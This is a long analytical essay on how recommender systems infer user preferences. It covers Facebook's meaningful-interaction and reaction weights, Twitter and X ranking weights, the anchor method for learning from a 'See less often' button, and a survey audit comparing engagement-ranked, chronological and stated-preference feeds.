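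Ashton and Franklin identify two limits to this support. A person with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. And a recommender could learn to change people's preferences about their preferences, and then change their other preferences with their apparent consent. Stability isn't a very strong argument either, because a person can feel ashamed of a harmless pleasure her whole life.

Impulse also has some merit. When Ruth reflects, she may be too severe, or may have absorbed other people's ideas about how a serious person spends an evening. Someone who plans every hour may get most of her fun from the evenings when the plan fails. A hedonist wouldn't much care whether Ruth chose the clips on impulse or after reflection, as long as she enjoyed them.

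Kleinberg and colleagues reject the idea that every appeal to impulse harms users, and they work through a case in which the items that hook people are also the more valuable ones. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, and Ruth's other numbers stay the same, her net value peaks at about 6.5 when p is roughly 0.55, compared with 5 if there were no hooks. But the extra value is to her reflective side, and an impulse that she never endorses on reflection still counts for nothing.

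Their choice seems right for the guest who hopes someone will move the chips, because refilling the bowl frustrates a clear wish. It is harder to defend for a guest who has no such wish and merely wouldn't have planned to eat so many.

### Designing against temptation

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) design a recommender around a similar division. Each item has an enrichment, which is how well it provides what the user genuinely wants, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. She chooses the option with the highest weighted mix of the two, and her options always include something outside the platform.

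Because of that outside option, recommending the most enriching item can backfire. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

Suppose Ruth puts a weight of 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation. A woodworking lesson with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.5. Gossip on another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, scores 4.75. If the platform recommends the lesson, she reads the gossip instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends a furniture-making contest with 5 on both measures, which scores 5, she watches the contest and gets an enrichment of 5.

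In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, Anwar and colleagues found that ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by ratings when the users' alternatives to the platform were less enriching and more tempting than the platform itself. This result complicates the usual complaint about clicks. In their example, a user watches cat videos that do little for him but keep him from gambling online.

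When users have something better to do than anything on the platform, the design instead encourages them to leave. The paper suggests that if a student should be revising for an exam, the platform might deliberately recommend a dull informational video about large language models, which would probably send the student back to work.

Anwar and colleagues compare their approach to libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions should steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to refuse. But they deny that choosing between enrichment and revealed preference is really paternalistic. They describe it as a choice of "which 'self' to serve", and say that their system only uncovers desires that temptation obscures. This is a fair reply to the charge that they impose their own morality, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism, because the platform has still decided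 which of the student's selves to serve and arranged its recommendations accordingly.

They also propose letting users choose at the outset between their system and one based on engagement, which would answer much of the objection. They predict that everyone would choose theirs, because it would serve the same self that makes the choice. This prediction assumes that people sign up in a reflective mood, but someone who installs a video app at the end of a long day may knowingly want the cat videos.

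The system also needs data to estimate enrichment. Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment affects ratings more than it affects choices, reasoning that people think harder when they rate. In their test on MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million film ratings, they go further and treat ratings as a measure of enrichment alone. If people rate films highly because critics admire them, the system will learn to recommend what people think they ought to like.

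### The same behaviour fits almost any goals

Gabriel argued that a platform would still need such assumptions even if it collected more data on behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't remove the need for assumptions.

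They describe a person as a set of goals and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, any set of goals can be paired with a planner that produces exactly her behaviour. The proof is trivial, since one can pick a planner that ignores the goals and always produces what she does.

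Three pairings of goals and planner fit everything Ruth does:

1. She has no goals and simply acts as she does.
2. She is perfectly rational, and at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
3. She is perfectly irrational. She wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

All three pairings predict every click Ruth will ever make. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pairing's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pairing that fits Ruth must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these three contain hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

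A sensible account of Ruth might be that she wants to learn woodworking, likes some gossip and finds it hard to stop. To predict her evenings, it would have to specify how strong each weakness is and when it affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is more complex than the three above, though they don't prove it. They do prove that if both halves of the sensible account are reversed, so that she has the opposite goals and is correspondingly bad at pursuing them, the result is about as simple as the original. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Ruth wants the lessons or wants to avoid them.

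These results hold for "reasonable" programming languages. Someone could design a language to make the sensible account very short, but only by already knowing which account was sensible.

Nobody believes that Ruth is perfectly irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people rule out such accounts by relying on shared "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. Those assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, and they vary. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, though some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

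The theorem strongly supports the premise that a person's records, including her survey answers, don't settle which records to trust. But it doesn't establish that the missing assumptions must be a view of what is good for her. Some of them look like ordinary psychology. For example, someone who always did the worst thing by her own standards would be very unlikely to survive long enough to become one of the platform's users, and one can believe that without any theory of interests.

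Evidence from inside a person's brain might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may think he has an even better hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her call is consistent with either motive. An observer could tell which she had by seeing whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's confident manner, but only if the observer knew what the processes in her brain represented.

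Psychology can probably rule out the perfectly irrational Ruth. It is less useful for choosing between her impulsive and reflective preferences, because she really has both. To choose between them, a platform needs a view about which preferences should count.

### Newer models and a study of Netflix

Later modellers have had to build in assumptions of the same kind. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) add creators who compete for recommendations and can raise engagement by investing in quality or by using easier tricks such as clickbait. In their model, better content tends to contain more tricks, and they found the same pattern in Twitter data. They also prove that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending items at random. But they define tricks as whatever raises engagement while making users worse off. To apply the result to a real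 platform, someone must first decide which features of a video are tricks, and people who value impulse differently will decide differently.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulate recommenders that suggest restaurants, parks and other outings to artificial travellers, who can't recover their time and money if a trip disappoints. An ordinary recommender left 39.7% of the travellers worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. A version that withheld suggestions whose expected regret was too high, about 45% of them, reduced this to 31.3%. Uğurel and Yabe could count the harmed travellers because they had written the formula for each traveller's welfare, but no platform has such a formula for its users.

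Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, studied real people and were more cautious about welfare. All but one of the researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor there. They fitted a model to the viewing of two million American users and about 7,000 films and series. Using the model, they estimated that engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches something on a given day, would fall by 4% if Netflix replaced its recommender with a standard method from about a decade earlier, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

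Netflix had run an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each of eight groups. When tested against the results, the model predicted fairly well how viewing would shift between titles, so the estimates are probably a decent guide to what people would watch.

They do not estimate how much better off people are. Zielnicki and colleagues think higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but they "refrain from making precise claims" about the value of recommendations to users, because different mechanisms could produce the same rise in viewing. A good recommendation might save someone twenty minutes of searching for a film she will love, or it might persuade her to start a series at eleven at night when she had meant to go to bed. Netflix records that she watched something that day in both cases.

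Their results also make it harder to treat viewing as evidence of a preference that existed before the platform made a recommendation. They estimate that recommending a title to an average user nearly triples the chance that she watches it. Some of that increase must come from people learning about titles they already had reason to want, and some may come from people watching whatever is put in front of them. Researchers studying Twitter have asked users directly whether they wanted the posts selected for them based on engagement.

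## How Facebook and Twitter decided how much each action counts

A feed like Twitter's ranks posts by adding up the actions it predicts users will take, so someone has to decide how many likes a reply is worth. A company that trains a chatbot on several rewards likewise has to weigh them against each other. Facebook's staff set the weights for its feed by hand in 2017, and leaked documents record their reasons and doubts. At Twitter, three researchers tried to learn the weights from data, but found that they first had to pick one action to trust as a sign of what users value.

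### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Through 2017, people commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook, and wrote fewer posts of their own. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less public motive in internal documents, which was staff's fear that people might stop using Facebook altogether if the decline continued.

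Metz's CNN Business report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes a December 2017 note in which Facebook staff asked how, in little over a month, they could use science to weigh a like against a comment. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found it meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Staff also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write.

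The scale for the first half of 2018 looked like this:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare with no text added | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different points for invitations.)

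The survey asked what people find meaningful, while the experiments measured what gets them to post again. Someone may write more after receiving comments because she feels closer to her friends, or because she is in a quarrel. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook didn't appear to have asked people about the content of posts and comments. Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five distinct tokens, which are roughly words, so an insult like "You are a complete idiot" would qualify.

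### Five points for any reaction

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Choosing one took an extra step, which Facebook treated as a sign that the post had made a greater emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Its account draws on The Washington Post's reporting on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to Congress and the US financial regulator.

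Before the launch, one employee asked whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with controversy. According to a report carried by the Brazilian outlet Canal Meio, the employee gave the example that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, whereas a post headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry faces and therefore much wider distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote "engagement bait".

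An angry face is also hard to interpret. Ruth might press it because a post is offensive, or because her local hospital is closing and she is glad a friend told her. When a user asked for a dislike button, Zuckerberg suggested using the angry face. A Facebook researcher pointed out in December 2019 that this would show the user more posts like the ones they disliked, because the formula still counted an angry face four times as much as a like.

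By then the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In January 2020 Facebook decided to lower the weight of all the reactions but keep their weights equal. An employee explained that the caution was "about imposing judgement on different emotions' values".

Equal weights also involve a judgment, though that employee evidently thought they avoided one. Using them means treating delight at a birth and fury at a rumour as equally good reasons to show a post to more people, and that choice needs defending too. Still, the employee's caution had some merit. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* notes an argument made inside the company that anger is a core human emotion and can help give rise to protest movements against corrupt governments. A company that discounts all anger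 will discount some justified anger.

In September 2020 Facebook approved separate weights for reactions. Love and care got 2 points, haha, wow and sad got 1, and angry got 0. Metz found that staff had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable" for the angry face. That reason concerns Facebook's reputation and would apply whether anger helped or harmed users.

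According to the Post's account of the documents, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after Facebook cut the weight on the angry face, and they were as active as before. If that is right, Facebook had gained little from the old weight, even commercially. The same overhaul changed the weights on the other reactions, so the cut to the angry face may not explain all of the improvement.

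### Was anger favoured?

Facebook gave the love, haha, wow and sad reactions five points each, the same as anger. Techdirt objects that the Post's headline, which contrasted five points for anger with one for a like, led readers to think Facebook had singled out anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used love about 25 to 30 times as often as angry, so love did far more to promote posts overall.

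The objection is correct about Facebook's intentions. But the total number of each reaction matters less, because ranking compares one post with another. A post that drew angry faces gained on every post that drew only likes, however many hearts other posts received. The weights may have been neutral in aim between the emotions, but their effect was plainly not neutral, because they rewarded provocation.

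The angry face was probably not the largest part of the problem either. Suppose Ruth posts a photo of a stool she has built, and gets 60 likes and 2 significant comments from friends. Her cousin posts an insult about a politician, and gets 5 likes, 20 angry faces and 10 significant comments. Leaving out the multipliers, the 2018 points are:

Ruth's stool: 60 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 120

Her cousin's insult: 5 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 405

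With the angry face at zero, the insult still scores 305. Only a lower weight on comments would put the stool first.

Facebook's researchers were worried about comments and reshares too. Hagey and Horwitz report that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt they had to either make bad content or underperform. Parties and publishers have an interest in blaming Facebook for what they post, but the complaints came from several countries and match what the company's own analysts were finding.

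Facebook staff proposed removing a bonus for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Removing it had reduced false content in early tests on political and health posts. In April 2020 Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version, but according to an internal memo he said Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier as a proxy for interactions that are good for people, and was now judging a change meant to protect people by its effect on that proxy.

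A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the change was no "sea change", since the feed had always considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why a team works on limiting the damage. Every set of weights does reward something, but that doesn't justify choosing this one. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good answer to anyone who blames the formula for polarisation, but the staff claimed only that it rewarded outrage.

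*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites some evidence on whether MSI did what Zuckerberg had promised. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a group who had gone six months without it. In another 2018 test, the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%. These results are weak evidence against MSI, because ranking changes almost never shift broad measures of well-being enough for an experiment to detect. But they do mean that Facebook kept its weights without having confirmed the benefit it had announced.

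### Twitter's published weights

Twitter published part of its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that no major platform had released its engagement formula before. Twitter stores the weights separately from the code because it changes them so often.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives Twitter's main weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. A reply that the tweet's author engaged with was worth 150 likes, according to a 2023 analysis cited in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). In August 2026 the company, by then called X, published new weights that cut the weight of a reply to 5. Copying a link to a post now counts 40 times as much as a like,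 according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

These figures give no evidence that users had come to care less about replies. Li and Gao separate the two steps of the calculation. The platform forecasts how likely a user is to reply, and it can check that forecast against what she does. It also decides how much a reply counts, but this is "a judgment made by the platform", and her behaviour can't show it to be mistaken.

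Adding up the weighted actions lets any action make up for the lack of another at a fixed rate, so a tweet that draws enough quick likes can rise without a single thoughtful response. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated it on tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of tweets linking to unreliable sources. A rule that held a tweet back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations reduced it considerably, with no loss of engagement. But their rule counts every reply as thoughtful because replies take effort to write, even though insulting replies take effort too.

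### Learning the weights from one trusted action

In 2020, Milli and colleagues tried to do without a hand-written list of weights at Twitter. They worked on notifications, which alert users to tweets that an algorithm picks for them.

They begin by treating whether a user values a tweet as a yes-or-no variable that nobody can observe. Twitter sees only what she does with the tweet, so the system should rank tweets by the probability that she values them, given all her actions.

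Records of behaviour alone can't supply that probability, because they don't show whether the user valued the tweet. So the researchers chose one action, the anchor, and assumed that they knew what it meant. Twitter's notifications had a "See less often" button, and they assumed that users never press it on a tweet they value. They also assumed that a press means the same thing whatever else the user did with the tweet, and that it doesn't cause any of the user's other actions. They then inferred what every other action means from how often it occurs together with the anchor.

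A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose that users press "See less often" on 1% of all tweets, and that half of all tweets are unvalued. Valued tweets never get a press, so all the presses fall on the unvalued half, where the rate must be 2%. If that 2% holds regardless of what else users do, then for any action:

share valued = 1 − (anchor rate among tweets with that action) / (anchor rate among unvalued tweets)

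Say users press the button on 0.8% of the tweets they reply to. Dividing 0.8 by 2 gives 0.4, so 40% of those tweets are unvalued and 60% are valued. If they press it on only 0.2% of the tweets they retweet, 10% are unvalued and 90% are valued. A retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a reply, and nobody had to choose a weight for either. The figure of one half is an assumption. Milli and colleagues also made it, but they argue that it mostly rescales the results.

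The simple version does not work well for clicks, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is and dismiss it once they know. If the anchor rate among clicked tweets is 1.2%, the formula implies that only 40% of them are valued, so a click would count against a tweet. Similarly, with the real data, an early version of the model gave a clicked tweet a 32% chance of being valued, compared with 50% for tweets in general.

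Milli and colleagues then let the chance of a press depend on whether the user had clicked on the notification or opened it. In the invented example, if people who click press the button on 4% of the tweets they don't value, the 1.2% press rate implies that they value 70% of the tweets they click. To estimate how much clicking or opening changed the chance of a press, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They describe this method as rough and say it needs care. An algorithm built to get clicks will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

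They fitted the final model to three days of notifications:

| Action | Estimated chance that the user values the tweet |
|---|---|
| Click | 65% |
| Reply | 93% |
| Like | 95% |
| Retweet | 96% |
| Lingering for more than 20 seconds | 99% |

The model also captures distinctions that a weighted sum can't. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the user opened the notification from her phone's home screen (91%), but much weaker evidence if she clicked on it while already in the app (64%).

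Retweets score slightly higher than replies in the table, whereas Twitter's 2023 formula made a reply worth 13.5 retweets. This conflict doesn't prove either list wrong. They cover different parts of the product, and a company may give a rare action a high weight just because its predicted probability is so low. The disagreement is sharper over lingering, which scores higher than a retweet in the table. Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula appeared to ignore lingering, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share.

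### A different anchor

Suppose Twitter replaces "See less often" with a button marked "This misled me". Users again press it on 1% of all tweets, and the designer again assumes that half of all tweets are unvalued and that nobody presses the button on a tweet she values. People retweet many rumours that turn out to be false, so the rate among retweeted tweets is 1.2%. They reply mostly to friends, and the rate among tweets that get replies is 0.4%.

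| | Valued, if the anchor is "See less often" | Valued, if the anchor is "This misled me" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets the user replied to | 60% | 80% |
| Tweets the user retweeted | 90% | 40% |

The order has reversed, even though users replied to and retweeted the same tweets. In the first column, "valued" means something like "the user doesn't want fewer such tweets", and in the second it means "the user found this reliable".

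Facts about users can rule out some anchors. Milli and colleagues discuss the like button as a possible positive anchor, on the assumption that people value what they like, but warn that people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Even if "This misled me" were an excellent measure of whether tweets mislead people, though, the designer would still have to decide whether she wanted to measure that.

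"See less often" involves a similar decision. Ruth might press it on a woodworking lesson because the notifications arrive while she is at work, or on the singers' feud because she enjoys it too much and wants to stop. The model records the feud as having no value to her. A hedonist would disagree, but someone who trusts her reflective side would think the model was right.

This is why Milli and colleagues say that a designer using their method faces "a normative question about what the designer values". She must choose the anchor and a diagram of which actions influence which before she can use data to determine how much a reply indicates about value. This is a real improvement on Facebook's 5 and 30, because it replaces a dozen weights that nobody can quite explain with one main assumption that she can state in a sentence and other people can dispute. But the choice of anchor still depends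 on her values, and the users whose actions supply the data have no say in it.

### What checks of validity can settle

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure things like intelligence or depression, which nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a measure is valid, meaning whether it captures what it is supposed to capture. Milli and colleagues take five kinds of evidence from the standard handbook on testing, and apply them to a feed:

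1. Content: do the available actions cover what the designer means by value? Clicks alone wouldn't.
2. Cognitive processes: do people act for the reasons that the designer supposes?
3. Internal structure: do the actions relate to value, and to each other, as theory predicts?
4. Relations with other variables: does the measure predict, for example, what users say in surveys about content they value?
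5. Consequences: once the system optimises for the measure, do more users complain or leave?

They carried out only the third check. They expected that nearly every action would raise the probability of value, and that a like would raise it more than a click. They rejected two earlier models partly because the results didn't fit these expectations. Their explanation for the second failure is convincing, since they found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking. But they kept adjusting the model until engagement counted as evidence of value, so the final ordering can't be independent proof that engagement indicates value.

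The other checks can reveal many mistakes without any philosophy. If Facebook had asked people before launch why they press the angry face, it would have learned that the reaction is ambiguous. Its researchers later ran the fourth kind of check on "haha", the most common reaction to political posts. They found that the more hahas a political post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. If "meaningful" was supposed to include any of those things, giving a haha five points was a mistake.

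But each check compares the measure with something the designer already trusts. The study of hahas relied on viewers' survey answers. The check on consequences treats users leaving as a bad sign, so a feed fails it if a bored student leaves to go back to her revision. Validity evidence can show that a designer isn't measuring what she meant to measure, but not what she should measure.

### What practitioners reported

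Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. They discussed what platforms had learned from signals other than engagement. They often judged a signal by retention, or whether people keep coming back.

The participants agreed on retention as the goal, but not on how to find the best weights. Experiments can try only a few of the possible combinations, and records of past behaviour mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. So even a company that has decided what to value can't simply work out the weights from its data.

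Most platforms also give weight to quality scores, which rate a post for everyone rather than predicting one user's response. Facebook ranked posts without some of these scores for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had stopped the experiment after a month, it would have drawn the opposite conclusion about what its users preferred.

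Buttons like "See less often" have a different weakness, which is that on most platforms at most a few per cent of users touch any control over ranking apart from the follow button. The presses they do get are informative and tend to agree with quality scores and surveys. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict when users would dismiss a post and used it in ranking. Survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. This gives some support for choosing a negative button as the anchor. But people sometimes report or dismiss posts to hurt an opponent's reach, and those presses reveal little about whether they valued the post.

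According to the paper, surveys about individual posts are among the most promising signals, and five of the seven platforms already used them. One platform reported that its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The wording of a question also greatly affects the answers. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?", and asking whether a post is "worth your time" sets such a low bar that the answers barely separate good posts from very good ones.

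Participants said a platform can also try different wordings of a survey question until an innocuous one justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook had decided which posts to demote before it asked users the question.

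## Asking Twitter users what they want to see

Facebook's staff had to guess what people meant by an angry face. A platform can avoid that kind of guess by showing someone a post and asking whether she wants to see more like it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, put this question to 806 Twitter users and compared the answers with what Twitter's ranking had chosen for them. (Smitha Milli had earlier worked on the anchor method for Twitter's notifications, with different colleagues.)

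The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This kept them from picking out whichever results looked best afterwards. In February 2023, each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in Twitter's personalised feed, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, to make a chronological feed. The participant then answered questions about all the tweets, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. The study covers 1,730 pairs of feeds, including some from people who took part more than once.

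For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the side its author opposed, and how it made them feel about people on the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each tweet they had rated. The researchers scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and used this score as the participant's stated preference.

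### What the engagement ranking changed

Milli and colleagues give their results in standard deviations, which here measure how far users' average scores in the chronological feed typically fall from the average across users. Some people follow angrier accounts than others, and the standard deviation for expressed anger was about 0.4 points on the 0–4 scale. The engagement ranking raised expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations, or nearly 0.2 points, which is almost half the typical gap between one person's chronological feed and the average person's.

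| | Effect of engagement ranking (standard deviations) | Share of tweets, chronological feed | Share of tweets, engagement feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author is at least slightly angry | +0.47 | 18% | 26% |
| Tweet is hostile to the side its author opposes | +0.24 | 9% | 12% |
| Reader feels at least slightly angry | +0.27 | 15% | 20% |
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 | 63% | 65% |
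| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 | 60% | 56% |

Users wanted to see the tweets in the engagement feed only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted to see the engagement feed's political tweets less. They said they did not want to see 22% of the political tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. They also felt worse about the other political side after reading the engagement feed, by 0.17 standard deviations.

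The engagement feed made people happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly by whether users come back. A hedonist would have to weigh the extra happiness against the extra anger to judge which feed was better for people.

Experiments at Twitter had already found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Their behaviour therefore favours the engagement ranking, but their answers barely favour it overall and go against it on politics. As with YouTube's surveys, the data don't show whether to trust the behaviour or the answers.

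In the study, the chronological feed contained tweets from the accounts each user had chosen to follow, and it was calmer than the engagement-ranked feed. This weakens a common defence of engagement ranking, that an angry feed only reflects the angry accounts its owner follows. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, though, because it favours whoever posts most often. Reuters and The New York Times appeared in it more than any other account, and the engagement-ranked feed showed far less of both.

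### A feed built from people's answers

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the roughly twenty tweets she had rated. They put the tweets she wanted at the top, followed by those she was indifferent to and then those she didn't want, broke ties at random, and kept the top ten. This part of the study was exploratory and not preregistered.

The stated-preference feed was much less angry than the engagement feed and made readers happier. It was still slightly angrier than the chronological feed, by 0.11 standard deviations. It was also less partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and hostile tweets about the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement feed.

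Suppose Ruth supports one party and sees a tweet calling the other party's voters idiots. She says she wants more tweets like it. Her neighbour, who votes for the other party, says no to more tweets like it. A system that follows stated preferences will show such tweets to Ruth and hide them from her neighbour. The people the tweets insult have no say in whether Ruth sees them, because the question was only about what she wants to see.

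Milli and colleagues discuss a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. This suggests that people correct their partiality about race and religion when they stop to think. The pattern was reversed for political sides on Twitter, so people may favour their own party on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, a desire theorist who trusts reflection has to count Ruth's wish to see her opponents insulted as part of what is good for her. An objective list theorist who thinks it is good to understand one's opponents would disagree, whatever Ruth says.

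People's answers also left much of the ranking undecided. Participants said yes to more than 60% of the tweets, so a typical person wanted more tweets than the feed could hold, and a random draw decided which of them she saw. The researchers also tried breaking ties by taking half a point off any hostile tweet, which put hostile tweets she wanted below the other tweets she wanted but still above any she was indifferent to.

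| Feed | Expressed anger (0 to 4) | Political tweets hostile to the reader's opponents | Stated preference (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.55 | 34% | 0.53 |
| Stated preference, random ties | 0.40 | 33% | 0.89 |
| Stated preference, ties go against hostile tweets | 0.34 | 17% | 0.90 |

If Ruth wants 13 of her 20 tweets and 4 of those 13 are hostile, a random draw gives her a feed with about three hostile tweets on average, while the other rule gives her one. She said yes to every tweet in both feeds, so the designer can't tell from her answers which rule to use.

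The second rule seems better to me than a coin toss, since it spares other people some hostility without any measured loss to the reader. But the survey may have missed a loss, because with only three possible answers, Ruth couldn't say that the hostile tweets were her favourites. A ten-point scale would produce fewer ties, and reducing hostility by the same amount would then probably mean overruling some people's answers.

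Milli and colleagues could also have asked a different question. They cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify divisive content and shouldn't. That survey was about what platforms should do for everyone, while the audit was about what people wanted in their own feeds. A person can oppose divisive content in general and still say she wants to see a particular insult aimed at her opponents, without contradicting herself. A designer who wants to follow what people say has to decide which of these statements to follow.

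### How far the audit reaches

The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. Twitter could choose from a far larger pool, which might include civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to see. The test was also easier than a real platform's task, because the researchers had each person's answers about the tweets they were ranking. A platform has to predict those answers for tweets it hasn't asked the user about, and one company at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said its predictions correlated only weakly with real answers.

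The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users as a whole. In the audit, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. Participants were also paid to read and rate every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many.

The study also captured each person's feeds at single moments. Over months, authors may respond to an engagement ranking by writing angrier tweets, and users may end up following angrier accounts. The chronological feed would then become angrier too, which would hide part of the ranking's effect. On the other hand, the changes in how people felt about the other side may not last. Guess and colleagues found that feed algorithms had no significant effect on such feelings in experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months.

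The engagement feed may also have reflected more than engagement. About one in twelve of its tweets came from Elon Musk, who owned the company. His tweets appeared there 1,387 times, compared with 151 times in the chronological feeds. The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the feed partly reflected what he wanted people to see.

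Twitter became X in July 2023, and its ranking has changed a great deal. In July 2026, X fixed a fault that may have filled the main feed with posts from accounts that users didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). The same month, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check that it matches the running system, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports. In August, X published its new weights together with the code that ranks and filters the main feed, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. According to Antipov, the release includes penalties for negative reactions.

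One of those penalties gives more influence to something close to a stated preference. X predicts how likely each user is to mark a post "not interested" and subtracts more points the likelier that is. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on this prediction went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. He puts the weight on a like at 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" cancels nearly 79 predicted likes.

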